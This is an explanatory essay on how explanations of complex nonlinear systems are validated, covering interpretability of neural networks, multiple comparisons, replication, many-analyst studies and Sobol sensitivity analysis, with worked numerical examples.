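# The credibility of explanations of high-dimensional nonlinear systems, and how they are validated

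## What does an explanation of a complex system claim?

A living cell contains thousands of kinds of molecules that speed up, slow down or block one another's reactions. Cells, climates, brains and large neural networks (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) are all high-dimensional nonlinear systems. They are high-dimensional because they have a great many variables, and nonlinear because the effect of changing one variable depends on the values of the others.

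An explanation of a complex system is an account of why it behaves as it does. It is mechanistic if it identifies the parts that produce the behaviour, what each part does and how the parts depend on each other. An explanation's credibility is how far the evidence justifies relying on it for a stated purpose. The purpose matters because an explanation good enough for choosing the next experiment may be far too weak for approving a drug.

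### Interaction

The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") shows the basic difficulty with only two inputs. It gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way. Flipping either switch changes the light, so the position of the upstairs switch alone doesn't show whether the light is on. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, either input alone provides 0 bits of information about the output, while both together provide 1 bit, which fully determines it.

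Interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several inputs and the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a system has two inputs, and its output is 0 when both are off. Turning on either input alone raises the output by 1, so the separate effects sum to 2. Turning on both leaves the output at 0, so the interaction is −2.

Someone who studied one input at a time while the other varied at random would find that neither had an average effect, and might conclude that neither matters. The problem grows quickly with more inputs. The same kind of function on twenty inputs, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1, has about a million input combinations, and someone who knows any nineteen of the inputs still can't predict the output better than chance. Most real systems are far less extreme, and single variables usually carry some information, but nobody can assume that in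 advance.

### Unknown equations, and too many equations

Nobody has the full equations for a cell or an ecosystem. Biologists don't have a complete list of the variables either, and they can measure only some of them at once.

In a climate model, by contrast, programmers wrote the equations, and anyone with the code can read them. But nobody can follow millions of linked updates in their head and see why the simulated rain moved north. A neural network is also too complex to follow this way, and no programmer wrote the part that produces its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the developers themselves do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

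In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should study a trained network roughly as biologists study an organism, by breaking a behaviour down into sub-tasks, assigning each sub-task to a part, and testing the assignment by experiment. One of their cases is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone when a paper label with the word "phone" is stuck on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this mistake, and identifying the label as the influential part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict.

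Networks differ from biological systems in one respect that makes them easier to study. A researcher can read every number in a network, run the same input again under identical conditions, and overwrite any number to see what changes, which no physiologist can do with an organism. So when an explanation of a network is wrong, lack of access is usually not the reason.

### The parts of a neural network

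A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Training sets some of the numbers used in the calculation, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the network computes between an input and its output are called activations, and they change with the input. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with 0, a step that makes the neuron nonlinear.

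Two neurons are enough for XOR. Let neuron A add the two inputs. Let neuron B add them and subtract 1, again with 0 in place of any negative result. The output is A minus twice B:

| First input | Second input | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Reading an activation means looking up an entry in the A or B column. B is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so "B detects both" is a natural interpretation. Researchers often automate this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations. Changing an activation means overwriting the entry and running the rest of the calculation. Holding B at 0 in the last row makes the output 2. This is an ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component. In activation patching, the new value comes from another input instead.

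Large language models do arithmetic of this sort with billions of weights, and most use a design called the transformer. The model first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each head computes how much a position should draw from other positions, then brings over a mixture of their information in those proportions. Blocks of neurons called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) then transform the list at each position separately.

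Neither kind of component replaces the list. Each adds its result to it. Write h₀ for the starting list, and aₖ and mₖ for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add. After three layers, leaving aside some rescaling, the list is

h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃.

This running total is the residual stream. One can study the contributions to it separately to some extent, but they interact. For example, m₃ depends on everything before it, so removing a₁ also changes most of the later terms.

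Single neurons are awkward units of explanation because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other patterns in the activations that correlate with a concept and affect the related behaviour when someone changes them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats features as hypotheses about the variables that the model uses, unlike neurons and heads, which are parts of the architecture. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which steers a model towards refusing requests may be only one of several ways the model encodes refusal.

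A circuit is a part of a network's computation graph that someone claims produces a given behaviour. Its nodes are often attention heads and MLPs, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists single neurons and features as alternatives, so two circuits for the same behaviour may have different kinds of nodes.

### From prediction to explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might identify the state as Texas as an intermediate step, or it might have memorized the answer in training. To investigate, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a more readable stand-in for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features, and used it to draw a graph of which features influence which others. They then grouped related features by hand under labels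 such as "Texas" and "say Austin". The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including this one.

Interpreting a result like this as "the model works out the state first and then its capital" involves several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a variable predicts the behaviour, which requires only that the prediction hold up on new cases. The Texas step does well by this standard. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) ran 100 questions of the same form, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country, and an automatic procedure found features for that step in 97. But a system can contain information without using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues,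 2026) points out that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, yet only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

To show that a variable causally affects the behaviour, researchers have to change it and compare the behaviour with and without the change. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku itself. The "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model gave other state capitals. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such a result shows only that intervening at this place changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, not that this is *the* mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompts.

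The effect of disrupting a part also doesn't settle what the part does. Hu and colleagues give the example of a song region in the zebra finch brain. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage there recover their song. The sudden silencing had upset downstream circuits, so its effect was a poor guide to the region's own function.

A claim that a component plays a particular role therefore needs a prediction that would be wrong if it played another role. If the "Texas" features represent the state whose capital the model will name, then replacing them with "California" features should produce "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues took California features from a matching question about Oakland, used them to replace the Texas features, and got "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the loss of "Austin" when the Texas features were suppressed,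 since many kinds of damage could cause that loss but few would produce the capital of California. The team had also fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any effects. Their procedure holds some activations at set values, which guarantees part of the agreement between the graph and the internal effects, so they put most weight on the model's outputs.

The remaining claim is that this account is right rather than another. Testing it requires naming the rival accounts and finding an experiment for which they predict different results. Hu and colleagues describe such an experiment on mice. Neurons in both halves of the motor cortex stay active while a mouse waits to make a movement. Each half might sustain this activity alone, both might do so redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern recovered quickly, but when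 they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Both results were needed to conclude that either half can sustain the activity and that the link between them lets one restore the other.

The Dallas evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Lindsey and colleagues report that the two-step route coexists with a shortcut. There is also more than one way to describe the route. For the same question in Gemma, a family of Google models, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) starts from a graph of 1,182 features. A human description of the graph uses 22 features in five groups, and an automatic description uses 458 in eight. The two don't necessarily conflict, since one could be a coarse summary of the other, but a successful swap with either set of features would not rule out the other description.

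Papers in the field often leave this step implicit. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would single out its explanation. The papers tended to present good test scores as evidence for causal claims. The ten were chosen deliberately, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole field. A second audit, of 30 papers with two human coders, found a similar pattern, though its exact counts depended on the coding rules.

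### Four ways to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sorts the ways explanations go wrong into four kinds. Its title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number and some matched by chance.

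The salmon is a case of **estimation error**, in which the result reflects the accidents of a particular sample, random starting point or choice of settings. If you flip a hundred fair coins seven times each, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one lands heads every time. If you report only that coin, it will look biased. More data and a correction for the number of tests deal with this kind of error.

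**Misspecification** occurs when even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, and more data does not help. For example, a household might try to explain its heating bills with a straight line from January to December. The bills are high at both ends of the year and low in the middle, so the best line is nearly flat and misses the seasonal pattern, however many years of bills it is fitted to. A researcher would have a similar problem when looking for a concept along a straight direction in a network that encodes it on a curve.

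Even a perfect measurement can fail to support a claim if there is a **mismatch** between what someone measured and what they claim. Counting the books on a friend's shelves tells you how many she owns, but not how many she has read. Similarly, finding a concept in a network's activations with a probe doesn't by itself show that the network computes the concept. Much of the information about the concept may already have been in the input. One way to check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights.

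The last kind is **non-identifiability**, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as the deepest. Suppose a porch roof rests on two beams, either of which could carry it alone. If the right beam is removed and the roof stays up, one might conclude that the left beam was holding it, but removing the left beam instead would lead to the opposite conclusion. Neural networks have a lot of this redundancy, and other components can take over when a researcher removes one. Better methods could resolve the porch case, for example with a load gauge under each beam, but in a large network nobody knows in advance where to measure. Until someone finds out, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class, meaning every explanation that the available evidence cannot tell apart, rather than only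 the one the method returned.

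## Why do controlled experiments and replication often fail to settle the question?

Researchers usually choose between rival explanations by running a controlled experiment, in which they change one thing, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in the outcome to the change. They usually check the result by replication, or running the experiment again. Both methods work well when few variables matter. For example, a cook testing whether salt raises the boiling point of water has to keep the air pressure constant but can ignore nearly everything else in the kitchen.

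Controlled experiments are less informative when variables interact. Holding a variable constant keeps it from confounding the comparison, but also hides how the effect depends on it. Suppose a staircase light has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and someone studies it with the downstairs switch taped down. Flipping the upstairs switch up turns the light on every time, but the rule "up means on" is false whenever the downstairs switch is up.

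### Too many combinations to test

The obvious remedy is to repeat the experiment at other settings of the controlled variables. Take a system with thirty variables, each of which can be on or off. Even with perfectly precise measurements, the number of settings to test depends heavily on which interactions are possible:

| Possible interactions | Settings to test |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| Between pairs of variables | 466 |
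| Between pairs and triples | 4,526 |
| Any | 1,073,741,824 |

At one experiment a second, the last row would take 34 years.

Bar-Yam (2013), in *The Limits of Phenomenology*, builds a general argument on this growth. He starts with a strict empiricist, who records how a system responds to each condition and refuses to theorise about what is inside it. Behaviourism, the school of psychology that described behaviour without reference to the brain, came close to this. For such a researcher, a complete description of the system is a table with one row for each condition. Bar-Yam then assumes that any response could go with any condition, so the rows already filled in give no help with the others. If specifying a condition takes I_C bits and specifying a response takes I_A bits, the table has 2^(I_C) rows of I_A bits each, and its total size is

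I_S = I_A × 2^(I_C) bits.

Pavlov's experiments with dogs had three yes-or-no conditions: whether the dog had previously heard the bell with food, whether the bell was ringing now, and whether food was present. The dog either salivated or didn't, so a table of its response to every combination of conditions needs only 8 bits. Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the size of the table. A table of a person's responses to sentences of about 200 letters, at roughly one bit per letter, would have about 10^60 rows. Nobody could fill that in, so Bar-Yam concludes that complex systems need theory even more than simple ones do. Only a model that predicts the untested rows makes the task manageable.

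The number of groups needed in a medical trial grows in the same way. If a drug's effect might depend on ten yes-or-no facts about the patient, such as pregnancy or heart disease, comparing treated with untreated patients in every combination takes 2,048 groups. At 100 patients per group, that is over 200,000 people.

The formula is correct, so the argument depends on the assumption that one row gives no information about another. Bar-Yam himself shows that this is false of real systems. He estimates that a complete physical description of a human being would take about 10^31 bits, which is far too few to specify 10^60 independent responses. He also points out that strict empiricism was never "model free". Anyone who runs a drug trial on a few hundred people and applies the result to others assumes that most differences between people don't matter.

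The theorem therefore rules out a method that nobody fully follows, but it still shows that every conclusion about untested conditions depends on an assumed regularity. That assumption can be much weaker than the word "theory" suggests. Assuming that variables interact only in pairs reduces the number of settings that need testing from a billion to 466, without explaining the mechanism. A researcher can partly test the assumption by predicting the results at another thousand settings and then trying them. If the predictions hold, large exceptions are probably uncommon. Rare ones could easily remain, since a thousand random checks would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs at one setting in a million. Bar-Yam accepts this limit and says that modelling is necessary but can't provide certainty.

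Looking inside the system can also reduce the number of tests needed. Bar-Yam describes how chip designers, who can't test every input to a processor with hundreds of pins, build it from modules that they can test separately. Two modules with fifteen inputs each need 65,536 tests, plus some tests of the connection between them, instead of about a billion for all thirty inputs together. This works because the designers made sure the modules affect each other only through known connections, which nobody did for a cell.

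### When a few variables are enough

Wentworth is more optimistic in *Science in a High-Dimensional World*. He imagines early scientists who want to know what determines the speed of a sled on a slope. As far as they know, billions of variables could matter, including the phase of the moon. They standardise the sled, its weight, the surface and other variables until, with about a dozen fixed, the sled reaches the same speed every time. Although that speed is of little use to someone with a different sled, the scientists have learned that the moon, and everything else that kept changing during the runs, makes no difference once those dozen variables are fixed.

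The reasoning uses mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a dozen variables predict the sled's speed perfectly, no uncertainty remains for other variables to reduce. If they predict it to within 1%, the others can account for at most the remaining 1%. The other variables may still influence the speed through the dozen. For example, rain slows the sled by wetting the slope, but someone who knows how wet the slope is doesn't need to know whether it rained to predict the speed.

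Wentworth therefore thinks that scientists should spend much of their time tracking down unexplained variation. In one of his examples, a biologist notices that some of her yeast cultures flourish and others die, although she prepared them all the same way. She checks their position in the incubator, mutations, viruses and more, and eventually finds that using starting cells of the same age removes most of the variation. Failed replications are useful too, because if the same recipe gives a different result in another laboratory, and the difference is not due to chance, some uncontrolled variable must differ between the two.

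Perfect prediction rules out the influence of other variables only if they varied during the experiments. If two switches control a light and the downstairs one is taped down, the upstairs switch predicts the light perfectly, and no unexplained variation remains to reveal the other switch's effect. Wentworth gives the example of air pressure, which would be about the same in every laboratory studying sleds. He argues that a condition shared by all laboratories is probably shared by most places where people will use the result. This is reasonable for sleds but less reassuring for cell biology, because laboratories usually give cells plenty of oxygen and nutrients, while many cells inside a tumour get little of either.

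After finding the relevant variables, researchers still have to work out how they combine. Wentworth's method makes the exponent in Bar-Yam's formula much smaller, but even a dozen remaining variables with ten levels each have a trillion combinations.

Whether a small set of variables exists is an empirical question. Wentworth thinks it usually does, because things interact directly only with what is near them, and a few quantities can usually summarise distant influences. For example, changing one protein in a cell may slightly alter most of the others, but each protein interacts directly with only a small share of them. This is a good reason to look for a small set, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can measure the variables in it. The history of science is also a biased sample, because the fields that found such sets have the most successes to report.

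If no small set of variables determines the outcome, controlling a dozen variables, or even a hundred, still leaves it unpredictable. Researchers can then try to predict averages, much as one can predict the distribution of ten thousand die rolls without being able to predict any single roll. But an average may not describe any individual case. For example, a drug that helps half of its users and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero.

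Sanbonmatsu, Cooley and Butner (2021), in *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science*, argue that in much of psychology there are often too many possible causes to manipulate, and some causal relations change over time. Psychologists therefore tend to test claims that an effect occurs sometimes, or in some conditions. For such claims, they argue, a positive result is more informative than a negative one, because a negative result is compatible with the effect occurring elsewhere. But they treat a positive result as possible only if the claim is true. With noisy data, a positive result can also occur by chance, and this becomes more likely as a researcher searches more variables.

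### Searching thousands of variables

Suppose a biologist compares the activity of 10,000 genes in patients and healthy people, and that 20 of the genes matter to the disease. Her test detects a gene that matters 80% of the time (its power). It also wrongly flags an irrelevant gene 5% of the time (its significance threshold). On average she will find

20 × 0.80 = 16 genes that matter, and

9,980 × 0.05 = 499 genes that don't.

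Only about 3% of her 515 findings are true, although she made no mistake in any single test.

This is the problem of multiple comparisons. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000005. The chance of even one false finding in the whole search is then at most 5%. But if the measurements follow a bell curve, the power falls from 80% to about 4%, so she would expect to find fewer than one of the 20 genes. Getting back to 80% would take nearly four times as many people. Researchers often use a milder correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

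Dividing genes into those that matter and those that don't is a simplification. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* criticises the idea that the main goal of science is to separate true relationships from null ones, and the use of such calculations to claim that most published findings are false. In a system with many interactions, nearly every gene may have some effect in some context. A gene that acts only in combination with another might show no average difference between the groups, and no threshold would reveal it.

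*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* shows how multiple comparisons can produce false positives. Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs. For each voxel, a small box-shaped piece of the scanned volume, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. Using a significance threshold of 0.001 and ignoring groups of fewer than three voxels, they found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column. Both disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

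At a significance threshold of 0.001, a typical scan of 130,000 voxels would produce about 130 false positives by chance alone. Ignoring small clusters doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels still gave significant clusters in pure noise almost every time. They also found that 193 of 260 studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 properly corrected for multiple comparisons, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did.

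These corrections don't help with errors unrelated to the number of tests. If people move their heads slightly whenever a picture appears, the signal really does change with the pictures, and it can pass any threshold. Bennett and colleagues mention another such error, in which a researcher selects voxels for their strong correlation with some behaviour and then reports that same correlation. The selection favours voxels in which noise raised the correlation, so the reported value is too high.

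### Repeating a study

Replication is good at removing chance findings. If the biologist retests her 515 genes on new people, about 13 of the true findings and 25 of the false ones will pass again, so a third of the remaining findings are true. After another round, she will have about 10 true findings and 1 false one.

Now suppose that 100 of the irrelevant genes are sensitive to the time of day, and that the clinic takes blood from patients in the morning and from healthy volunteers in the afternoon, which gives each of those genes an 80% chance of passing the test. If both replications keep to the same schedule, about 51 of the 100 will pass all three times, alongside the 10 genes that matter and 1 chance finding. Only 16% of the surviving findings are true, even though each was successfully replicated twice.

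Separate teams can share an error because they use the same model of instrument, recruit the same kind of volunteers or leave the same software on its default settings. They may also share an expectation, and a team that gets the result it expected has less reason to look for faults than one that gets a surprise.

In *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate*, Devezer and Buzbas describe an experiment as a combination of background knowledge, data collection procedures, a statistical model, methods of analysis, and the data. An exact replication collects new data and keeps everything else the same, except that the background knowledge now includes the earlier result. How often a result recurs therefore depends on all of these components as well as on whether the result is true. They had earlier simulated a community of scientists searching for a true model. In some scenarios the simulated scientists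 reached 100% reproducibility without finding the true model, and in others they made true discoveries that they couldn't reproduce.

A replication usually differs from the original experiment in ways that nobody fully knows. It may fail because the original result was false, because of chance, or because the new team introduced an error. A success is ambiguous too. Devezer and Buzbas show that a series of inexact replications estimates the average success rate across the different experiments rather than the original's rate. A false result that would almost never recur in exact replications can therefore appear to replicate 80% of the time in a series of similar-looking studies.

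Small differences between laboratories may be enough to change an experiment's conclusion. *How strong is the rhythm of perception?*, a multi-team replication of a hearing experiment, compares the teams that found the strongest and weakest effects. If each had worked alone, the two teams might have reached opposite conclusions. Choosing the extremes exaggerates the difference, and chance probably explains part of it, but differences in audio equipment and experimenters may also have contributed.

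Devezer and Buzbas are right that replication can't eliminate the uncertainty that comes from sampling, but when chance was the only problem, the biologist's two replications raised the share of true findings from 3% to about 90%. Devezer and Buzbas's argument is much stronger for errors that a study and its replications share. For instance, repeating an experiment exactly on a neural network with the same inputs reproduces every number, including any that result from a mistake in the method.

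They still see several uses for replication, such as making an estimate more precise or deliberately changing conditions to find out where a result holds. They object to using it as a verdict on whether a result is true, because they think most experiments aren't ready for that. They think researchers should first vary the conditions systematically, find out which ones the result depends on, and design an experiment around those, much as Wentworth's yeast biologist does.

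### Seventy teams and one dataset

Even when researchers have the same data, their results can depend on how they analyse it. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected gambles with an equal chance of winning one sum or losing another. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular brain region. They could use their normal methods and had to answer yes or no to each hypothesis.

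No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. For three others only 6% did, and for the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% for an even split. Researchers in the field who bet on the results in prediction markets expected well over half of them to be significant, but only about 28% were.

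*The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the experiment, argues that some of the disagreement might come from the format, since two nearly identical brain maps can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. Before the teams applied their cut-offs, many of their maps were strongly correlated. But when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same cut-off and region boundaries to every team's map, the answers still varied about as much. Earlier choices must also have mattered, and teams with smoother maps were more likely to report a significant result.

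A few teams made mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that were roughly the reverse of the majority's. Four of the seven had not properly separated the brain's response to the size of a possible win from its response to doing the task. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that avoidable pitfalls explain part of the variability in experiments of this kind. How much they explain is unclear, and Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, still describe the root causes of this variability in brain imaging as an open question.

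Brain imaging could be an unusually bad case, because its analyses have so many steps. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many collaborators sought a more representative picture in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). They drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. All the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies. Experiments did better than observational studies, but the analysts were unanimous for less than half of the experiments. The sample left out studies whose data were unavailable or whose published numbers the project couldn't reproduce, so the wider literature may be less robust than these results suggest.

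A common remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data. This makes it much harder to try twenty analyses and report only the one that worked, which is the multiple-comparisons problem with analyses in place of voxels. But it doesn't ensure that the plan is good. If each of the 70 teams had registered its own plan and followed it exactly, they would still have disagreed.

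Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend running several analyses of the same data and combining them. When they pooled the teams' maps, they found significant activity somewhere in the brain for eight of the nine hypotheses, and evidence for four of the hypotheses themselves. But as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes, this approach assumes that every analysis is correct, which was not true of at least four teams here. All the analyses also used the same 108 people, so pooling them couldn't correct anything that went wrong during scanning. Agreement between analyses can't expose a mistake they all make, so Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also recommend trying each method on simulated data, where the right answer is known.

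## How can one tell which variables matter?

Computer models avoid some of the problems of laboratory experiments because the user can set every input exactly and run the program as often as the budget allows. But when many inputs interact, it is still hard to tell which ones drive the output. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in an output comes from each input, alone and through interactions with other inputs.

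An epidemiologist whose forecast depends on twenty poorly known quantities has to decide which to measure better and which she can safely leave at a rough guess. The two decisions require different measures of a quantity's importance.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest measure is the local sensitivity, which is the derivative of the output with respect to an input, ∂Y/∂Xᵢ, at one setting of all the inputs, usually the modeller's best guess. One number is enough for a linear model, where the derivative is the same everywhere, but in a nonlinear model it may differ at every setting.

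Take a model with three inputs, each between −1 and 1 with a best guess of 0:

Y = X₁ + 3X₂X₃.

The derivatives are 1, 3X₃ and 3X₂. At the best guess they equal 1, 0 and 0, which suggests that only X₁ matters.

A one-factor-at-a-time design takes larger steps, moving each input across its whole range while the others stay at their best guesses. That doesn't help here, because moving X₂ from −1 to 1 changes nothing while X₃ is 0. Yet Y can be anywhere from −4 to 4, and X₁ alone moves it only between −1 and 1.

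Designs that vary one input at a time also explore very little of the space of possible settings. At a typical setting, several inputs are far from their best guesses at once, and these designs never test such a setting. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* illustrates the poor coverage with geometry. With three inputs, the space is a cube, and the tests lie on three lines through its centre, inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. This sphere fills 52% of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent share is 0.25%. These figures overstate the coverage, since the tests cover only a cross inside the sphere. Volume is also an imperfect measure, because no finite number of runs fills any volume.

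Many modellers still change one input at a time. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from many fields in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. Among the sensitivity analyses whose method was clear, 42% changed one input at a time, although only 7% of the models were clearly linear. The title overstates this result, because a poor design can still rank the inputs correctly, and Saltelli and colleagues didn't rerun the models. They give understandable reasons for the habit. A modeller who changes one input knows what caused the change in the output, and changing many at once makes a program more likely to crash. A thorough analysis may also show that a forecast is too uncertain to use, which the client may not want to hear.

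### Splitting up the variance

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their whole ranges. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution, then works out how much of the output's variance (its average squared distance from its mean) comes from each input and each combination of inputs. The standard measures of these contributions are Sobol indices.

Let f₀ be the mean output, and let E[Y | Xᵢ] be the average output when Xᵢ has a given value and the other inputs vary. The separate effect of Xᵢ is

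fᵢ = E[Y | Xᵢ] − f₀.

In this notation, the interaction of two inputs is

fᵢⱼ = E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀.

Continuing with triples and larger groups splits the model into a sum:

Y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ + Σ fᵢⱼ + … + f₁₂…d.

Each term after f₀ averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Now multiply two different terms together. At least one input appears in only one of them, and if the inputs are independent, averaging over that input first makes the whole product average to zero. So when one squares Y − f₀ and takes the average, all the cross-products vanish and only the variances of the terms remain:

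Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d.

The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the variance that comes from its effect alone, Sᵢ = Vᵢ / Var(Y). Its total index, Tᵢ, adds the shares of all the interactions that involve it. Equivalently, Tᵢ is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if one knew every input except Xᵢ.

Suppose the inputs in the example are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], so that each has mean 0 and variance 1/3. The term X₁ contributes a variance of 1/3, and the term 3X₂X₃ contributes 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, for a total of 4/3. For any fixed value of X₂, the average of 3X₂X₃ is zero because X₃ has mean 0. X₂ therefore has no separate effect, and by the same reasoning neither does X₃.

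| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.75 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.75 |

A modeller who kept only the inputs with a sizeable first-order index would discard X₂ and X₃, which account for 75% of the variance. Using the total indices avoids this mistake. They add up to 1.75 because the interaction is counted once for each of its inputs. The modeller could also detect the problem from the first-order indices, which add up to only 0.25, so the remaining 0.75 must come from interactions.

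The zeros are still correct as first-order indices, which measure the share of the variance that one would expect to remove by learning an input's true value. Learning X₃ alone removes none on average, because the variance falls from 4/3 to 1/3 if X₃ is 0 but rises to 10/3 if it is 1. The epidemiologist should therefore use first-order indices to choose a single quantity to measure next, and total indices to decide which quantities she can leave as guesses.

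### Estimating the indices

For most models nobody can do these averages by hand, so modellers estimate them from random runs. A common procedure for a model with d inputs is:

1. Draw N random settings of all the inputs and write them in a table A, one setting per row. Draw another N for a table B.
2. For each input i, copy A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call this copy Aᵢ.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the d copies, and estimate Var(Y) from the outputs.
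4. For the total index, take the difference between the outputs of A and Aᵢ in each row, square it, average over the rows, halve the result, and divide by Var(Y).
5. For the first-order index, subtract the output of A from that of Aᵢ in each row, multiply by the output of B, average over the rows, and divide by Var(Y).

Matching rows of A and Aᵢ differ only in input i, so input i causes any difference between their outputs. Matching rows of B and Aᵢ share only input i, so any correlation between their outputs comes from the effect input i has on its own. In the example, two settings that differ only in X₂ give outputs that differ by 3X₃ times the change in X₂. The square of this difference averages 2, and half of that divided by the output variance, 4/3, is 0.75.

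The total index comes from changing one input at a time. It picks up interactions because each comparison starts from a different random setting instead of always from the best guess.

The procedure takes N(d + 2) runs, where N is the sample size and d is the number of inputs. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) reports that estimating the index of one input to within 10% can take 10,000 runs. Even with N at 1,000, ten inputs need 12,000 runs, which would take 500 days on one machine if each run takes an hour.

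### Models with many inputs

Modellers often begin with a screening method that needs relatively few model runs to find inputs they can ignore. The Morris method starts at a random setting of the inputs, changes one input by a large step, then changes another from there, until every input has moved once. Repeating this from r random starting points, usually between 4 and 10, takes r(d + 1) runs for a model with d inputs. Dividing each change in the output by the size of the step gives an "elementary effect". The average absolute size of an input's elementary effects measures its influence, and their spread shows whether its effect depends on the setting.

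In the example, the elementary effect of X₁ is always 1 and that of X₂ is 3X₃. Over many starting points spread evenly across the range, 3X₃ averages to 0, but its absolute value averages to 1.5, so the Morris method would rank X₂ above X₁. Interactions make an input's elementary effects vary between starting points, but so does a curved effect of a single input, and the method can't tell the two apart. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) slightly overstates this limitation by describing the method as unable to detect interactions.

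Iooss and Lemaître applied the method to a simple model of a river and a dyke with eight inputs. In 45 runs they found that the river's width, its upstream level and the length of the stretch had no noticeable influence, so they fixed all three. The effects on the height of the flood were close to linear, while the effects on its cost showed strong curvature or interaction.

Another approach averages squared derivatives over many random settings. Call this average νᵢ. For inputs uniform on [0, 1], it limits how large the total index can be:

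Tᵢ ≤ νᵢ / (π² Var(Y)).

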